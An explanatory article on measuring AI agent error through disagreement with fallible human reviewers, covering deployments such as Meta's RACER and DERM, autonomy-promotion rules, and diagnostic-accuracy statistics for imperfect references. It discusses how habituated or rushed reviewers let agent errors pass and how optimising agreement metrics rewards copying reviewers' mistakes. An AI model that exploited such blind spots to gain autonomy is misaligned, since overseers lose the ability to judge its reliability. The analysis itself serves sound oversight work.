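# Agent-Human Disagreement as a Measure of Agent Error When the Human Judges Are Unreliable

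## How are comparisons with human judges used to justify more autonomy for an agent?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as changing a program's code, paying an invoice or ruling on a customer's appeal, while a chatbot only returns text. An organisation that uses an agent usually starts by having people check what it does. This is slow and expensive, so the organisation eventually wants to check less. It often justifies doing so with a *human comparison sample*, a set of cases that both the agent and one or more human judges have decided. The *disagreement rate* is the share of those cases on which their decisions differ. If the rate is low, the organisation lets the agent act with less review.

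Meta applies a rule of this sort to a coding agent called RACER. An engineer gives RACER a "runbook", a prepared set of instructions for one kind of change, such as removing dead code. RACER writes the change and submits it for human review. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a runbook qualifies to skip that review if, over the previous sixty days, its changes caused no production incidents, engineers rejected or reversed few of them, and enough went live to make the record statistically meaningful. Its changes can then go live without a human reading them, provided each one passes fixed safety rules, a statistical risk score and a review by another AI model. Unlike incidents and reversals, which reflect what happened once the code was running, the rejection rate reflects only what engineers thought of it.

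An engineer may reject an agent's change because it is bad, but also because they misread it or preferred another way of doing the job. Data from skin cancer clinics in England give some idea of the proportions. The clinics use an AI called DERM, which classifies photographs of skin lesions and can discharge patients whose lesions it classes as benign. In *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, by the publicly funded English research body NIHR ARC KSS, consultant dermatologists gave a "second read" to the lesions that DERM had classed as low risk. They overturned 754 of the potential discharges, or 36%. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of the 754 anyway. Seven of the 754 turned out to be cancers, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas. Counting every disagreement as a DERM error would give about a hundred times the number of cancers found. The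 true number of wrong discharges probably lies between these two figures, since a lesion can deserve a specialist's attention without being cancer.

### Three ways to collect the sample

In a blind comparison, which can use old cases, the human decides without seeing the agent's answer. Oxipit's *AI autonomy in medical imaging three stages of deployment* describes how the company installs its chest X-ray reader, ChestLink. The process starts with up to a couple of years of a hospital's past images and reports. ChestLink then runs in the background while radiologists work as usual, and staff from the company and the hospital review the mismatches together. In such a background run, which engineers call *shadow mode*, the system records what the agent would have done but does not act on it. The main advantage of a blind comparison is that the agent's answer cannot sway the human, although both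 can still be wrong for the same reason. The drawback is that the agent saves nobody any work until the trial ends.

An approval design takes less extra work because it uses review that already happens. The human sees the agent's output and approves, edits or rejects it, and the organisation counts the edits and rejections. RACER's rejection rate and DERM's overturn rate both come from processes like this. In this design, agreement means only that the reviewer did not object, and reviewers may object less as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people reviewing code from AI agents and found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience. Approval samples can also miss one type of error. DERM's second readers looked at lesions that DERM proposed to discharge, so their overturn rate doesn't measure how often DERM sent patients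 to a specialist needlessly.

The remaining design is the audit, in which the agent acts and a human examines some of its decisions later. Meta does this with some code that its engineers write themselves. An automated reviewer called RADAR clears a low-risk change, the change goes live at once, and a person reviews it afterwards. An auditor can sometimes see consequences that no reviewer could have seen in advance, but any harm has already happened by then. The auditor also knows what the agent decided, so the judgement is no more independent than in an approval design. If the auditor reads only a fraction of the cases, the result depends heavily on who picks those cases and how.

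### From results to permission

Guidance for organisations that deploy agents now commonly makes wider autonomy conditional on demonstrated reliability, but often doesn't specify how much is enough. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises clinics new to DERM to consider starting with a second read and allows them to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It doesn't set an overturn rate for judging that confidence. It does keep the second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout a three-year evidence period, because the existing evidence includes fewer such cases. According to *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, a page by DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, updated guidance from December 2025 kept the same test of local confidence. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in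 running computer services, calls for repeated evidence from shadow runs and from "canary" releases, which expose a small part of the live system first. Utah has agreement figures from a pilot in which an AI handles prescriptions.

Other papers state the promotion rule as a formula, so readers can see each paper's assumptions about the human.

The simplest is the AI Autonomy Coefficient. Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, define α as the share of decisions that an AI makes alone. They want companies to meet a target, for example 0.8, before selling a product as AI. The system first has to be confident enough on enough of a reserved set of test cases. Then comes a blind trial in which the AI and a human decide each task separately, and every task on which they differ receives the label "Human-Required". The score is

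α = (all tasks − Human-Required tasks) / all tasks,

which is one minus the disagreement rate. In the authors' single case study a system scored 0.45 at first, went through three rounds of re-engineering and passed at 0.85.

That system went live while differing from the human on 15% of tasks, and the formula does not account for who was right. A task counts against the AI even if only the human was wrong, and it counts as evidence that the AI can work alone if both made the same mistake. The rule therefore treats the human as infallible, and a team that reworks its system to raise α has a reason to copy the reviewers' mistakes as well as their good judgement. Also, a task gets its label only after a human has decided it, so the trial alone does not show which new tasks the deployed system should hand over to a human.

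*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) builds on an approval design. Its agent moves through four tiers separately for each skill: it observes, then drafts work that a supervisor reviews in full, then produces outputs that a person must approve before they have any outside effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The evidence is the correction rate ρ, the fraction of outputs in a window that needed a human correction. Once the agent is drafting, promotion requires that ρ be lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling, and that a person authorise the step. If a validated automatic scorer exists, enough outputs must also clear its threshold. Read literally, the requirement of a falling rate would hold back an agent that had never needed correcting, because its ρ could not fall below zero. Demotion is automatic when corrections climb too high.

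The comparison assumes that reviewers correct what is wrong and leave the rest alone. If ten outputs in a hundred are faulty and the reviewer catches only five, ρ is 5% even though the agent's error rate is 10%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. They recommend periodic seeded checks, in which cases with known answers are added to the reviewer's queue. In a follow-up paper, *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), they also propose recording how long each reviewer takes, how often the reviewer rejects something and whether the reviewer opens the evidence. These records would expose someone who approves everything within seconds, but not a diligent reviewer who is mistaken. Seeded checks could reveal such mistakes, but the promotion formula doesn't include their results.

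The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) is a draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents. It has a shadow mode, a trial mode in which a human reviews every result, and a production mode in which the organisation's policy decides what gets reviewed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) lists agreement with human decisions and the override rate among the evidence for promoting an agent, along with abstentions, incidents, policy violations and cost. Its sample procedure also caps rejections, requires a minimum number of tasks and no critical incidents, and ends with human sign-off. The organisation sets every threshold.

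CHAP distinguishes overrides that only improve the agent's wording from overrides that replace its decision. Shahid and colleagues interpret a high rate of replacements as a sign that the agent "reaches the wrong decision". But they also warn against automatically treating overrides as ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. The warning is correct, and it weakens their interpretation of the replacement rate. If an organisation sets a maximum override rate, the procedure gives it no way to discount mistaken overrides.

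Some proposals rely less on the reviewer. In *Soei* (2026), coding agents gain and lose autonomy based on a scorecard that includes their performance on a "golden" set of test cases and the share of their claims that have passed verification. *READY or Not* (2026) makes the success rate of human review an explicit assumption, which a deployer can vary to see how the result changes. Overall reliability is a weighted average of the agent's success on the cases it handles alone and the human's success on the cases sent for review, so a weak reviewer visibly lowers the total.

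Meta's incident counts are, in one respect, stronger evidence than anyone's opinion. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR, from all sources, led to production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so much of that difference would probably have appeared no matter who reviewed them.

### Tests, reference standards and the two-by-two table

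Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They judge a new diagnostic test by comparing it with a *reference standard*, the best available judgement of whether each patient has the disease. A reference that is always right is called a *gold standard*. Many diseases have no gold standard, or have one that is too invasive to use on everyone, so researchers have to score the new test against a reference that is sometimes wrong. When an agent is compared with a human reviewer, the agent corresponds to the new test and the reviewer to the imperfect reference.

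Some conventions are necessary before the comparison can be exact. A *positive case*, here and throughout, is one in which the action ought to be stopped or sent to a person. The choice matters because everyday usage tends to run the other way, with "positive" suggesting approval. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the agent correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it correctly lets through. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 supplier payments, of which 100 ought to be held:

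| | Ought to be held (positive) | Ought to be paid (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the payment | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Agent pays | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 10%, sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%, and specificity is 855/900, or 95%. The agent's error rate, e_A, is the share of all cases that it decides wrongly:

e_A = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 6.5%.

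A different agent could pay 65 of the 100 bad invoices, hold none of the good ones, and have the same 6.5% error rate. Its sensitivity would be only 35%, and it would let through more than three times as many bad payments as the first agent. This difference doesn't show up in a single error or disagreement rate. The share of invoices that are bad also affects how often two judges would agree by chance, which a statistic called kappa is meant to correct for.

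The table's column headings give the true status of each case. In a human comparison sample, they become "human would hold" and "human would pay", so the same divisions measure agreement with a person, whatever the result is called. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes an AI that rules on sellers' appeals at a large online marketplace, with a senior human reviewer's decisions as the ground truth. The paper reports a result of 95.8%, which it calls alignment with human experts in the abstract and accuracy in the introduction. It also reports 100% precision on approvals, which means that the senior reviewer found no positives, in the terms used here, among the appeals the AI let through.

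Skin cancer is unusual in having a reference more reliable than either the AI or the dermatologist: histology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) used histology to score DERM, an AI system, and in-person dermatologists on the same biopsied lesions at a hospital in North West England. DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, while the dermatologists' leading diagnoses had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 61%. If those diagnoses had been the reference, every cancer that DERM flagged but the dermatologist listed as something else would have counted as a false alarm by DERM. The figures cover only lesions that looked suspicious enough to biopsy, because the rest have no histology. Agent decisions such as refunds or code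 changes seldom have an equivalent test.

### Where a disagreement comes from

Sometimes the agent is wrong. In the same hospital, human reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis and sent 80 on for an in-person appointment. Four of those 80 were cancers that DERM had called benign. An agent may also be wrong because it lacks information. Du and colleagues note that senior reviewers often overturn a decision because they consulted a supplier database or authenticated an invoice, and that what looks like bad reasoning by the first reviewer is often an "information gap". An agent that never saw the database has still decided the case wrongly, but it needs access to the database rather than a better model.

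Sometimes the human's decision is wrong, or it is recorded incorrectly. Oxipit found that some mismatches between ChestLink and radiologists came from misinterpreted reports, for instance because of a typing mistake. The radiologist may have read the X-ray correctly, but the comparison uses the recorded decision, so the mistake counts toward the disagreement rate.

In other cases there is more than one defensible answer. Du and colleagues describe an ambiguous match in a business registry, which one reviewer takes as insufficient proof and another as reasonable confirmation. If the marketplace's policy does not settle the point, neither reviewer has made an error. Many of DERM's overturned discharges may be of this kind. A cautious dermatologist can reasonably want to see a lesion that a colleague would reasonably send home, so the second reader was not necessarily careless in referring the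 307 patients whom hospital dermatologists later discharged. Where such cases are common, an agent and a human can disagree often without either being wrong. Retraining the agent on the reviewer's choices would lower the disagreement rate, but only by teaching it one reviewer's preferences. A clearer policy would give some of these cases a right answer.

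## What does the disagreement rate measure once the human can be wrong?

We can count errors only when a case has one right answer, as many do. If the choice is also yes or no, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two judges is wrong, as when the agent would hold an invoice and the reviewer would pay it. When both are wrong, they have given the same answer, so the case counts as agreement.

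Suppose an agent and a reviewer decide the same 1,000 cases. The agent gets 50 wrong and the reviewer gets 80 wrong, with 20 cases on both lists:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Agent wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The agent and the reviewer disagree on 90 of 1,000 cases, 30 where only the agent is wrong and 60 where only the reviewer is. The disagreement rate, D, is therefore 9%, although the agent's error rate is 5%.

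The general formula comes from the same addition. With e_A for the agent's error rate as before, let e_H be the human's error rate and b the *shared error*, the share of cases that both decide wrongly. The agent errs alone on e_A − b of the cases and the human errs alone on e_H − b, so

D = (e_A − b) + (e_H − b) = e_A + e_H − 2b.

In this example, the disagreement rate is 5% + 8% − 4% = 9%. The e_H term adds the human's mistakes to a figure that people tend to read as the agent's error rate. The 2b term subtracts each shared mistake twice, once from the agent's total and once from the human's, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

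### The range of possible agent error

In practice the organisation sees the 90 disagreements but not the table. Suppose it also knows that the reviewer is wrong on 8% of cases, perhaps from the seeded checks described earlier. Rearranging the formula gives e_A = D − e_H + 2b, or 1% + 2b. The organisation still doesn't know b, which could be anything from zero to the whole of the reviewer's 8%:

| Both wrong | Only reviewer wrong | Only agent wrong | Agent error |
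|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 5% |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 9% |
| 60 | 20 | 70 | 13% |
| 80 | 0 | 90 | 17% |

Every row has 90 disagreements and 80 reviewer mistakes. In the top row the agent makes one-eighth as many mistakes as the reviewer, and in the bottom row it makes more than twice as many. A larger sample would measure the 9% disagreement rate more precisely, but the agent's error rate could still be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

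In general,

|D − e_H| ≤ e_A ≤ D + e_H,

provided that D + e_H is no more than 1. (Above that, there are too few agreements to contain all the human's mistakes, and the upper limit becomes 2 − D − e_H.) The lower limit is an absolute difference because D can be smaller than e_H. If the reviewer makes 80 mistakes but the two disagree on only 50 cases, the agent must have repeated at least 30 of those mistakes. Its error then lies between 3% and 13%. An agent that never disagreed with this reviewer would have an error rate of exactly 8%. Once disagreement falls below the human's own error rate, further falls raise the minimum possible agent error.

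An approval process can easily reach the upper limit. If the reviewer sometimes approves bad work but never rejects good work, the reviewer is wrong only when the agent is also wrong, so b equals e_H.

The formula also implies that D differs from the agent's error rate by at most e_H. If the reviewer errs once in a thousand cases, D is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point. With a less accurate reviewer, D does not show whether the agent or the reviewer is better. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, a 2021 paper on judging models against human labels, similarly argues that nobody can call a model superhuman without a proper estimate of human performance.

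### When disagreement overstates agent error and when it understates it

Subtracting e_A from both sides of the formula gives

D − e_A = e_H − 2b.

The disagreement rate overstates agent error when the agent is wrong in fewer than half of the cases that the human gets wrong (b < e_H/2), and understates it when the agent is wrong in more than half of them. At exactly half, as in the middle row of the table above, the two rates are equal.

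When the human misjudges a case that the agent decides correctly, the disagreement rate counts an error the agent didn't make. When the agent makes the same mistake as the human, the rate misses a real error. The disagreement rate therefore overstates the agent's error rate if the agent is right on more than half of the cases the human gets wrong, and understates it if the agent is right on fewer than half. This threshold doesn't depend on the agent's overall error rate or the prevalence of positive cases.

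The direction of the bias depends only on the share of the human's mistakes that the agent repeats. An organisation could easily measure the wrong share by collecting known agent failures and asking how many the reviewer would have missed. In the opening example, the agent repeated 20 of the reviewer's 80 mistakes, so the correct figure is 25%. Starting from the agent's failures would instead give 40%, because the reviewer missed 20 of those 50.

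### Correcting for human error by assuming independence

To get a single estimate instead of a range, someone has to assume something about b. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent, so that the agent is no more likely to fail on a case the human gets wrong than on any other. Then b = e_A × e_H, and the formula becomes

e_A = (D − e_H) / (1 − 2e_H).

With D at 9% and e_H at 8%, this gives 0.01/0.84, or about 1.2%. The estimate is close to the bottom of the possible range, and it depends heavily on the figure for human error:

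| Assumed human error | Estimated agent error when D = 9% |
|---|---|
| 6% | 3.4% |
| 7% | 2.3% |
| 8% | 1.2% |
| 9% | 0% |
| 10% | −1.3% |

An error of one percentage point in the reviewer's assumed error rate either doubles the estimate of agent error or reduces it to zero. If errors are independent and the human is right more often than not, the true disagreement rate cannot be lower than the human error rate. A negative estimate therefore means that the figure for human error is too high, that the errors are not independent, or that disagreement in the sample was low by chance.

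The correction also favours the agent. It assumes that errors are independent, in which case D overstates the error rate of any agent that is wrong on fewer than half of all cases, so the corrected figure is always lower than D. If the agent and the human share many mistakes, lowering the estimate moves it away from the truth. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several such corrections from medicine, including a scenario with shared mistakes. The new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the reference had 90% for both, and their errors had a positive covariance of 0.05. With those settings, the test is wrong in 70% of the cases that the reference gets wrong. Disagreement would be 16%, against a true error rate of 20%, and the formula above would lower the 16% to 7.5%. All the correction methods in the study performed poorly when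 errors were correlated.

A blind comparison does not guarantee independence in this sense. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that detect dental disease in X-rays, calls a reference independent if whoever determined it had no access to the data under test. A dentist who meets that condition may still miss the same small lesions as the AI.

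When medical statisticians call errors independent, they usually mean *conditionally independent*, meaning that among cases with the same true answer, one judge's being wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. This does not imply b = e_A × e_H. The payments agent described earlier missed 20 of 100 bad invoices and wrongly held 45 of 900 good ones. Suppose a reviewer of the same invoices also misses 20 bad ones and wrongly holds 60 good ones. Under conditional independence, we would expect the two to miss the same 4 bad invoices (20% of 20) and wrongly hold the same 3 good ones (5% of 60), for a total of 7 shared mistakes. Multiplying their overall error rates, 6.5% and 8%, gives only 5.2 shared mistakes per 1,000 invoices.

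The extra shared mistakes arise because both judges find bad invoices harder than good ones. The disagreement rate here is 13.1%, so the simple formula would estimate agent error at 6.1% instead of 6.5%. This gap is small, but it grows if both judges do much worse on the same kind of case. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) found this confusion in earlier published work and showed that it led to an incorrect solution for the error rates of independent classifiers.

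### More than two possible answers

When there are several possible answers, the agent and the human can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose each must send a complaint to one of five departments, and the right one is billing. If the agent chooses legal and the human chooses shipping, they disagree, and in this case it is correct to count the disagreement as an agent error.

Shared error then has two parts. Let s be the share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer and d the share in which they give different wrong answers. Only s disappears from view, so

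D = e_A + e_H − 2s − d.

The limits on agent error, |D − e_H| and D + e_H, still hold, but the one-half rule changes. Disagreement now overstates agent error if, among the cases the human gets wrong, the agent gets more right than it gets wrong in the same way. Suppose the human misroutes 80 complaints. The agent routes 30 of them correctly, sends 20 to the same wrong department and sends 30 to a different wrong department. It is wrong on 50 of the 80, more than half, but it disagrees with the human on 60, so disagreement overstates its error by 10 cases.

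Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, use this effect to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabeled data by comparing its answers with those of other models. If a comparison model makes similar mistakes, the method overestimates accuracy, so they use a varied group of comparison models. The group can reveal a wrong answer either by giving the right one or by splitting among several other answers.

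An organisation could extend the independence correction to this setting, but it would have to assume how wrong answers are distributed. If there are k possible answers and every wrong one is equally likely, the denominator changes from 1 − 2e_H to 1 − e_H × k/(k − 1). With five departments, the estimate falls from 1.2% to 1.1%. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe equal likelihood as a strong assumption. Misrouted complaints about a late refund, for example, probably go to one or two plausible departments rather than evenly to all of them. Without some such assumption, the organisation would have to estimate many more rates, such as the twelve separate misclassification rates of a judge using a four-point scale.

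### What medical researchers found about the direction of bias

Medical research on imperfect references mostly concerns sensitivity and specificity, not total error. Researchers call these figures *apparent* when they are measured against a reference that can be wrong. Apparent sensitivity is the share of the reference's positives that the new test also flags.

The payments agent and the reviewer each catch 80 of the 100 bad invoices, but the reviewer also holds 60 good ones, for a total of 140. If their errors are conditionally independent given whether an invoice is bad, the agent holds 64 of the reviewer's 80 bad invoices and 3 of the 60 good ones. Measured against the reviewer's decisions, the agent's sensitivity appears to be 67/140, or 48%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

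Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give an exact expression for the gap. In the terms used here, and under conditional independence, apparent sensitivity falls short of true sensitivity by

(1 − prevalence) × (1 − human specificity) × (agent sensitivity + agent specificity − 1) / (share of cases the human flags).

For the invoices this is 0.9 × 0.067 × 0.75 / 0.14, or about 32 points. Human sensitivity appears only in the denominator, through the share of cases the human flags. The human's false alarms cause the distortion, and they easily outnumber the genuine positives when positives are rare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* works through a similar case with 10% prevalence. The reference correctly labels 90% of positives and 90% of negatives, and a classifier with a true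 sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 50%. Apparent specificity also falls, because the reference misses some positives.

As long as errors are conditionally independent, the bias always makes the new test look worse than it is, and it can be large. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical example of Valenstein's in which a true sensitivity of 98% appears as 67.1%. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that distortions may be considerable even when the reference is highly accurate.

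Gart and Buck had published a correction in 1966. Walter and Irwig explain why it needs outside information. A two-by-two table of agreement supplies three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, namely the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. Knowing the reference's sensitivity and specificity from elsewhere leaves three, which the table can supply if errors are conditionally independent. With f for the human's false-alarm rate, the solution for the agent's sensitivity is

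(share both flag − f × share the agent flags) / (share the human flags − f).

For the invoices, f is 60/900, or 6.7%, and the formula recovers the true 80%. The formula is as sensitive to its inputs as the simpler correction for total error. Underestimating f by one point would give 72%, and overestimating it by one point would give 91%.

The bias becomes harder to predict when the two judges tend to fail on the same cases. Subtil and colleagues' expression then has a second term for the dependence between errors, and a positive dependence offsets or outweighs the downward bias. Hawkins and colleagues show algebraically that the apparent figures can be too high, too low or exactly right, depending on which cases the reference gets wrong. According to Walter and Irwig, Vacek found in 1985 that positively correlated errors generally make estimated error rates too low when the estimates wrongly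 assume that two tests err independently. Walter and Irwig expect correlations in practice to be positive, since clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways.

In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a new test misses a much larger share of illnesses than a comparison with an imperfect reference test suggests, and the disagreement rate alone would conceal this. One patient in five is ill. The reference test gives no false positives but detects only half of the ill patients, while the new test detects 80% of them. If the two tests' results have a 0.4 correlation among ill patients, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 96%. Out of 1,000 patients, it appears to miss 4 of the 100 illnesses the reference detected, but it actually misses 40 of all 200.

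The example's other figures imply that the new test has a specificity of 90%. Its total error is then 12%, and it disagrees with the reference on 14.8% of patients. The disagreement rate therefore overstates total error, in line with the one-half rule, even though most of the missed illnesses don't show up in the comparison. When an agent's worst mistakes are missed positives, comparing it with human judges can likewise overstate its total error, which errs on the side of caution, while understating the mistakes that matter most.

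### Bounds without the independence assumption

Most corrections for a reference of known accuracy give a single estimate. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed seven such methods, and only the one by Emerson and colleagues gave an upper and a lower limit instead. Thibodeau had derived bounds in 1981, but only for cases where the errors are positively correlated and the reference is at least as accurate as the new test.

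Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, drops both requirements and derives the narrowest limits that the data allow. In one example, the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity. The new test and the reference are both positive for 45% of patients and both negative for another 45%, so they disagree on 10%. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%. This matches the formula for total error, which gives a range from |10% − 10%| = 0% to 10% + 10% = 20%. The range includes tests better than their reference, which a conventional study can never show.

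Obradović then adds an assumption called a "tendency to wrongly agree": when the reference is wrong about a patient of a given true status, the new test is at least as likely to be wrong as right. This gives a precise meaning to "highly correlated" errors, a term Valenstein had left undefined. The assumption is the one-half rule applied separately to positive and negative cases. If it holds for both, the range in the example shrinks to between 80% and 90%, so the 10% disagreement rate becomes the lowest possible error rate.

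The maker of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, compared it with PCR, a laboratory test that rarely gives false positives but can miss infections. If a swab picks up no virus, PCR will miss the infection, and a rapid test using a swab from the same place probably will too. Judged against PCR, BinaxNOW appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Assuming that PCR never gives false positives and catches 90% of infections, Obradović puts the true miss rate between 20% and 23.9%.

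That range is narrow partly because the assumption of perfect specificity rules out shared false alarms. The invoice reviewer does raise false alarms, so the range is wider. The agent and the reviewer both hold the same 67 invoices. If those include all 60 of the reviewer's false alarms, and the agent also missed every bad invoice that the reviewer missed, the agent's sensitivity is 7%. If all 67 are bad, and the agent caught all 20 bad invoices that the reviewer missed, its sensitivity is 87%. The organisation could know the reviewer's accuracy exactly and still be unable to distinguish between these two cases.

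## When is the human the one who is wrong?

Disagreement overstates an agent's error when the agent is right on most of the cases the human gets wrong, so the kind of mistake the human makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. An agent is less likely to repeat a tired reviewer's slip than a misreading caused by something confusing in the case itself.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these kinds of mistake with a model adapted from survey research and psychology. They write the label that person i gives to case j on occasion t as

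label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the right answer, β_j is error due to the difficulty of the case, ρ_i is the person's stable tendency to err, and σ_ijt is error from passing states such as fatigue. One of their illustrations is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. A person without medical knowledge calls this false every time. A distracted person might accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth on one occasion and reject it on another. Giving reviewers the same case twice would expose the distraction but not the ignorance.

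A human judge's ignorance or distraction affects only that judge, so it tends to push the disagreement rate above the agent's error rate. Difficult cases can mislead both the judge and the agent.

### A judge less capable than the agent

Suppose a reviewer is wrong on 8% of cases, and the agent is no more likely to fail on those cases than on any others. The better the agent gets, the more of the disagreement comes from the reviewer:

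| Agent error | Disagreement rate | Disagreements in which only the human is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.4% | 44% |
| 5% | 12.2% | 62% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 90% |
| 0% | 8.0% | 100% |

Cutting the agent's error rate from 10% to 1% only roughly halves the disagreement rate. If the organisation requires disagreement below 5%, even a perfect agent will fail.

A theorem about AI training goes further, and says that under certain conditions disagreement with a weaker judge guarantees improvement. In *weak-to-strong* training, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. The weaker model stands in for a human who supervises a more capable system. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the strong model's gain over its supervisor is at least as large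 as its disagreement with that supervisor. If d is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

d(strong, truth) ≤ d(weak, truth) − d(strong, weak).

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the strong model's predictions differ from the supervisor's by 0.04, the strong model's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric. Training selects the predictor closest to the supervisor's labels from all those the strong model could become. Suppose this set of possible predictors includes the truth and is *convex*, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members. Then the lines from the trained strong model to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth must be at least the sum of the squared distances from the strong model to each of them.

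Each condition can fail for a real agent. The theorem covers a model that has learned from this supervisor and fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can. An agent trained on other data may disagree with a reviewer because it is worse, and an agent that answers at random will disagree often. The agent may also be unable to reach the truth, for instance if it can't see a database that settles the case. Convexity holds when developers train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, but generally not when they retrain the whole network. If the agent can only approximate the truth, or training data are limited, the bound has extra error terms, which may exceed the guaranteed gain. A strong model flexible enough to reproduce every label, including the mistaken ones, will not disagree with the supervisor, so the theorem guarantees no gain.

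*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the error measures commonly used to train classifiers. It also relaxes the convexity condition by blending several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

These results concern numerical predictions such as probabilities, while a comparison sample usually records final decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, the inequality would become e_A ≤ e_H − D. By the limits derived earlier, e_A is also at least e_H − D, so the two would have to be equal, which happens only if the agent is never wrong where the human is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer's error rate was 8% and the disagreement rate 9%, so the inequality would put the agent's error rate at −1% or lower, which is impossible. The theorem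 is a reason to expect that a well-trained model can become more accurate than its supervisor, but an organisation can't use it to count the disagreements in its sample as cases the agent got right.

### Tired, hurried and poorly informed judges

The best-known evidence on tired judges is disputed. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper, cites a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, which found that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and rebounded after the judges' meal breaks. It also cites a reply in which Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who seldom win parole, tended to come up just before a break. The paper's other example is Eren and Mocan's finding that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after an upset loss by the state university's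 football team. An agent deciding the same cases would disagree with those judges more often after such a loss, even if its own error rate stayed the same.

How fatigue affects a comparison depends on how the organisation collects the sample. In a blind comparison, a tired reviewer's mistakes mostly appear as disagreements and make the agent look worse. In an approval design, tired reviewers can hide the agent's errors by approving them without checking carefully. If tired reviewers tend to refuse instead, as the parole study suggested, an approval design will also overstate the agent's error.

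Reviewers can also be wrong because they lack information or tools. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tried to measure how often reviewers reject acceptable work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches from a standard coding benchmark, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each patch.

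The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, rejecting 15 of the 47. On average they rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned small or subjective points. They also worked on old versions of the code, without the automated checks that normally run on a change. But the original acceptance isn't a gold standard either. It was another maintainer's decision, often made after the author had revised the patch in response to comments, and project standards may have changed since.

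To correct for maintainers' rejections of previously accepted human work, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. On average, the agents' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below their score on the benchmark's automated tests before the correction and 24 points below it afterwards. These rejections therefore account for just under a third of the original gap. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

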